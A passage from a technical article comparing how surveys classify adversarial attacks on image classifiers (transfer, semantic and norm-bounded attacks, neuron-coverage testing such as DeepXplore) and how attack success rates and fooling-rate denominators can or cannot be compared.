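| Chosen label, same model | Carlini–Wagner | warping |
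| Any wrong label, second model | MI-FGSM | ACA |
| Chosen label, second model | Logit | SemanticAdv |

A semantic change can also be norm-bounded. Darkening every pixel by 8/255 changes the lighting but stays within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and ACA puts a norm bound on a latent code.

Some norm-bounded attacks use semantic changes only during the search. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DeCoWA computes its gradients on warped copies of the image, and STM on copies mixed with restyled versions. Both then add ordinary noise of at most 16/255 to the original image. DeCoWA fooled a vision transformer 59.8% of the time and STM 56.7%, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM.

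Neuron coverage is a search objective, so it can also be combined with either norm-bounded or semantic changes. Harel-Canada and colleagues added it to norm-bounded PGD, while DeepXplore combined it with a brightness rule. Huang and colleagues list a distance for only four of the 14 entries in their comparison of testing methods, and those distances don't all serve the same purpose. They give L1 for DeepXplore, but its brightness rule sets no maximum distance, so they presumably mean the L1 distance its designers used to measure diversity.

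Some coverage methods also use existing attacks to generate test inputs. Surprise coverage measures how different a test suite's activations are from those produced by the training data. According to Huang and colleagues, its designers generated test inputs with FGSM, its iterative version, JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The same altered image can therefore count as a successful attack in one paper and as a test case in another.

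Another criterion, sign-sign coverage, is measured on pairs of inputs. A pair covers two neurons in adjacent layers if both switch on or off between the inputs and no other neuron in the first one's layer does. In a small example network from Huang and colleagues, the first hidden layer computes 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁ before negative values become zero. The input (0, 1) gives 1, −2 and 1, while (1, 0.5) gives 4.5, −1 and −0.5, so only the third neuron switches. The second neuron in the next layer goes from −2 to 13.5, so the inputs cover these two neurons. If two such inputs are close together and the network labels only one correctly, the other is an adversarial example.

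An untargeted attack can still use target classes, as AutoAttack does. Some untargeted transfer attacks use them within a single run. Wang and colleagues describe one, VA-I-FGSM, which adds gradients for other classes to those for the correct class. Its success rate averaged 32.3% over 13 networks, compared with 27.7% for repeated FGSM. VA-I-FGSM also takes larger steps, so the extra gradients may not explain the whole gain.

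### Why DeepXplore rejects an image that fools every network

DeepXplore and transfer attacks both involve several networks, but they have opposite criteria for success. In the four-pixel example, one change made all three models answer B instead of A. Treated as a transfer attack made on model 1, the change succeeds against the other two models, but DeepXplore would reject it because all three still agree.

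With two networks, the relation is exact. Suppose a targeted attack makes network 1 give the chosen wrong label on 100 images that both networks first classified correctly. Network 2 then answers as follows:

| Network 2's answer | Images | Untargeted transfer? | Targeted transfer? | Disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 40 | no | no | yes |
| Chosen wrong label | 45 | yes | yes | no |
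| Another wrong label | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Total that count | 100 | 60 | 45 | 55 |

Every image either transfers with the chosen label or creates a disagreement, so the targeted transfer rate and the disagreement rate add up to 100%. The untargeted transfer rate and the disagreement rate can add up to more than 100%, because 15 images count towards both.

Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks from a single surrogate almost always failed as targeted transfer attacks, but most succeeded by DeepXplore's criterion, which is disagreement between models. The surrogate always gave the chosen label and the victim did so at most 4% of the time, so the two models disagreed on at least 96% of the images.

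An untargeted attack on an ensemble lowers every network's confidence in the correct label, while DeepXplore tries to lower only one network's. The images DeepXplore generates should therefore transfer poorly among the networks it was run on.

Pei and colleagues look for disagreement between several networks so that they can make visible changes to an input without having a person check every label. They point out that an ordinary attack must either keep the change too small to see or have a person check the result.

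This conflict comes from DeepXplore's test for errors; neuron coverage itself is compatible with transfer. DeepTest compares one network's steering angle with the human driver's, so it can count an error that every other network shares. Huang and colleagues describe DLFuzz, another coverage-guided tool, as comparing a network's answers to the original and altered inputs, so it too could keep an image that fools every network. However, their summary table lists DLFuzz as needing several networks, which doesn't fit that description. A tester with labelled images and a small norm budget could also modify DeepXplore to keep both disagreements and shared errors.

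### Five ways to sort the field

Surveys divide the field differently, partly because they serve different purposes. Huang and colleagues cover ways to make networks trustworthy. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) describes attacks and defences for people new to the subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) covers only transfer, and Wang and colleagues mostly do the same.

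| Survey | First division | Transfer | Neuron coverage | Semantic changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | verification, testing, attack and defence, interpretability | a remark under attacks | under testing | rotation and warping, as "natural transformations" under attacks |
| Xu and colleagues | four parallel standards: target, knowledge, structure and bounds | a kind of black-box attack | no class | one of four perturbation structures |
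| Vassilev and colleagues | predictive or generative AI | a subsection under evasion | no class | no class |
| Gu and colleagues | optimisation or a trained generator | the whole subject | no class | no class |
| Wang and colleagues | untargeted or targeted | the main subject | no class | no class |

Even the two transfer surveys begin by dividing attacks differently. Gu and colleagues define untargeted and targeted transfer but sort attacks by how they produce the altered image, separating methods that optimise each image individually from methods that train a network to generate the changes. Wang and colleagues first separate untargeted from targeted attacks, then divide them into six kinds of method.

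Huang and colleagues count testing, but not attacks, as a way to certify a network, because passed tests can support a case that the network is safe. An attack can show that a network is fragile, but in their view a failed one gives no clear assurance. This distinction makes sense for certification, although the methods overlap. In two of the 14 entries in their comparison table, adversarial attacks generate the test inputs, and Huang and colleagues consider such attacks sufficient for simple criteria such as neuron coverage.

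NIST's taxonomy leaves out neuron coverage, apparently because its stated scope excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. In DeepXplore, a car steered towards the guardrail when the road scene was slightly darker. This could be such a failure, since a road can darken without an attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to disrupt a service, corrupt its answers or extract private information. Almost all the attacks compared here fall under the second goal, as "evasion" or "black-box evasion". They explain the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks only briefly, under white-box evasion. Their general definition of evasion describes changing an input's label to any class the attacker chooses, which fits only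 targeted attacks. The term "targeted poisoning" may also confuse readers. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the training data to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, so "targeted" refers to the inputs and not to a chosen label.

Although the taxonomy has no semantic class, its real-world cases mostly resemble semantic attacks. In one, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. In another, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. These cases support Gilmer and colleagues' argument that real attackers rarely need a tiny, carefully computed change.

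Xu and colleagues complain that surveys lack a common standard. Their own scheme usefully gives each attack four separate descriptions, much like a row of the family table. It doesn't include what is scored, so a test suite doesn't fit naturally into it. It also splits up the attacks that others call semantic, classing rotation and warping as spatial transformations, separate from noise, patches and semantic changes. They define a semantic attack as one that changes the input's "semantic meaning while maintaining perceptual similarity". This is nearly the opposite of the usual aim, which is to change the image visibly while keeping its meaning. For example, a colour shift that turns a red truck green is easy to see, but the picture still shows a truck.

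### One attack under two headings

Surveys classify the translation-invariant method (TIM) differently. Xu and colleagues list it in their table *Representative adversarial attack methods* as an untargeted, white-box attack that works by transformation. Gu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues group it with attacks that add norm-bounded noise and improve transfer by transforming the image while computing the gradient.

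TIM looks for noise that would still work if the image moved slightly in any direction. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, so it computes one gradient and replaces each value with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.4, and the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle value becomes 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the attack brightens that pixel instead of darkening it. TIM adds noise to the final image without moving anything in it, so calling it a transformation attack confuses how it searches for the noise with how it is allowed to change the image.

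The table also classifies similar attacks inconsistently. It lists DIM, which uses a surrogate's gradients and resizes and pads the image during the search, as targeted, black-box and noise-based, but Wang and colleagues list it as untargeted. The table calls the Carlini–Wagner attack untargeted, although its designers defined it with a target label and Vassilev and colleagues also describe a target class.

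A survey can change an attack's apparent goal by misstating when the attack stops. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes JSMA as aiming at a chosen class but stopping as soon as the network makes any mistake. In the original paper by Papernot and colleagues, the attack stops early only when the network gives the chosen label. The 97.10% success rate in that paper is for targeted attacks, but a reader relying on the survey could mistake it for an untargeted rate.

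### Which success rates can be compared

Two attacks' success rates are directly comparable if the experiments used the same images, model, perturbation budget, success criterion and denominator. Even when the criterion differs, the targeted success rate can't exceed the untargeted rate on the same altered images and model, because an image classified as the chosen wrong label is also misclassified. This isn't guaranteed for two separate attacks, because the targeted attack may use a better search method.

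Transfer attacks add another possible denominator. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as Q/P, where P is the number of altered images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim, but their list of terms defines it as the share of images that the victim misclassifies. Wang and colleagues divide by all altered images, whether or not they fooled the surrogate.

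This difference could reverse a ranking. In their benchmark of 1,000 photographs, the results for two attacks on the vision transformer were:

| Attack | Images that fooled the surrogate | Images that fooled the transformer | Rate over all images | Possible range of Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 492 | 119 | 11.9% | 0–24.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 999 | 145 | 14.5% | 14.4–14.5% |

MI-FGSM is ahead when the denominator is all images. The fooling rate instead uses only the images that fooled the surrogate, which number 492 for FGSM. FGSM fooled the transformer on 119 images, but the published figures don't include how many of those also fooled the surrogate, so we can't convert one rate into the other. FGSM's fooling rate could be anywhere from zero, if none did, to 24.2% (119/492), if all did, which would be well above MI-FGSM's. The choice of denominator hardly matters for MI-FGSM, because it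 fooled the surrogate on all but one image.

The rate over all images is more useful to an attacker who has to submit every image. The fooling rate is better for studying whether errors on one network carry over to another, but it can make a weak attack look strong because it leaves out images where the attack failed on the surrogate.

An average over several victim models can also hide differences between attacks. TIM and MI-FGSM had nearly equal average success rates in the same benchmark, at 38.8% and 38.3%. But against the defence DiffPure, TIM succeeded on 32.3% of images and MI-FGSM on 13.3%, while on an undefended Swin transformer MI-FGSM did better, with 28.1% to TIM's 19.0%.

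A low transfer rate may be due to a poor surrogate or a robust victim. One measure that Gu and colleagues describe helps to separate these causes by comparing the transferred change with one made on the victim itself:

transfer ratio = effect of the surrogate's change on the victim / effect of the victim's own worst change

In the four-pixel transfer example, moving each pixel by up to 0.15 can reduce A's lead over B by at most 0.75 on either victim. The change computed on the surrogate reduces the lead by 0.75 on victim 1 and 0.45 on victim 2, which are 1 and 0.6 times the maximum. The victims are equally vulnerable as measured by the maximum reduction, but the surrogate's change transfers better to victim 1.

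The budgets of semantic attacks are hard to compare. A 30° rotation and a hue shift have no common unit, so a higher success rate for one doesn't show that it is the better attack at equal strength. Human ratings can provide a common scale if the participants, instructions and original images are similar.

Pei and colleagues report that adversarial images covered 52.3% of a system's logic. This figure is a share of neurons, not a success rate, which would be the share of images that caused an error. Even two coverage percentages may not be comparable. For multisection coverage, Ma and colleagues count the share of sections that a test suite reaches, but Huang and colleagues, in their survey, count a neuron as covered only if the suite reaches all its sections. A suite that reaches three of four sections in every neuron scores 75% by Ma and colleagues' definition and 0% by the survey's.

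The number of disagreements also depends on how many networks the tester compares. For a fixed set of inputs, adding a network can create new disagreements but can't remove any, so a tool can report more errors even though the original networks are no worse.
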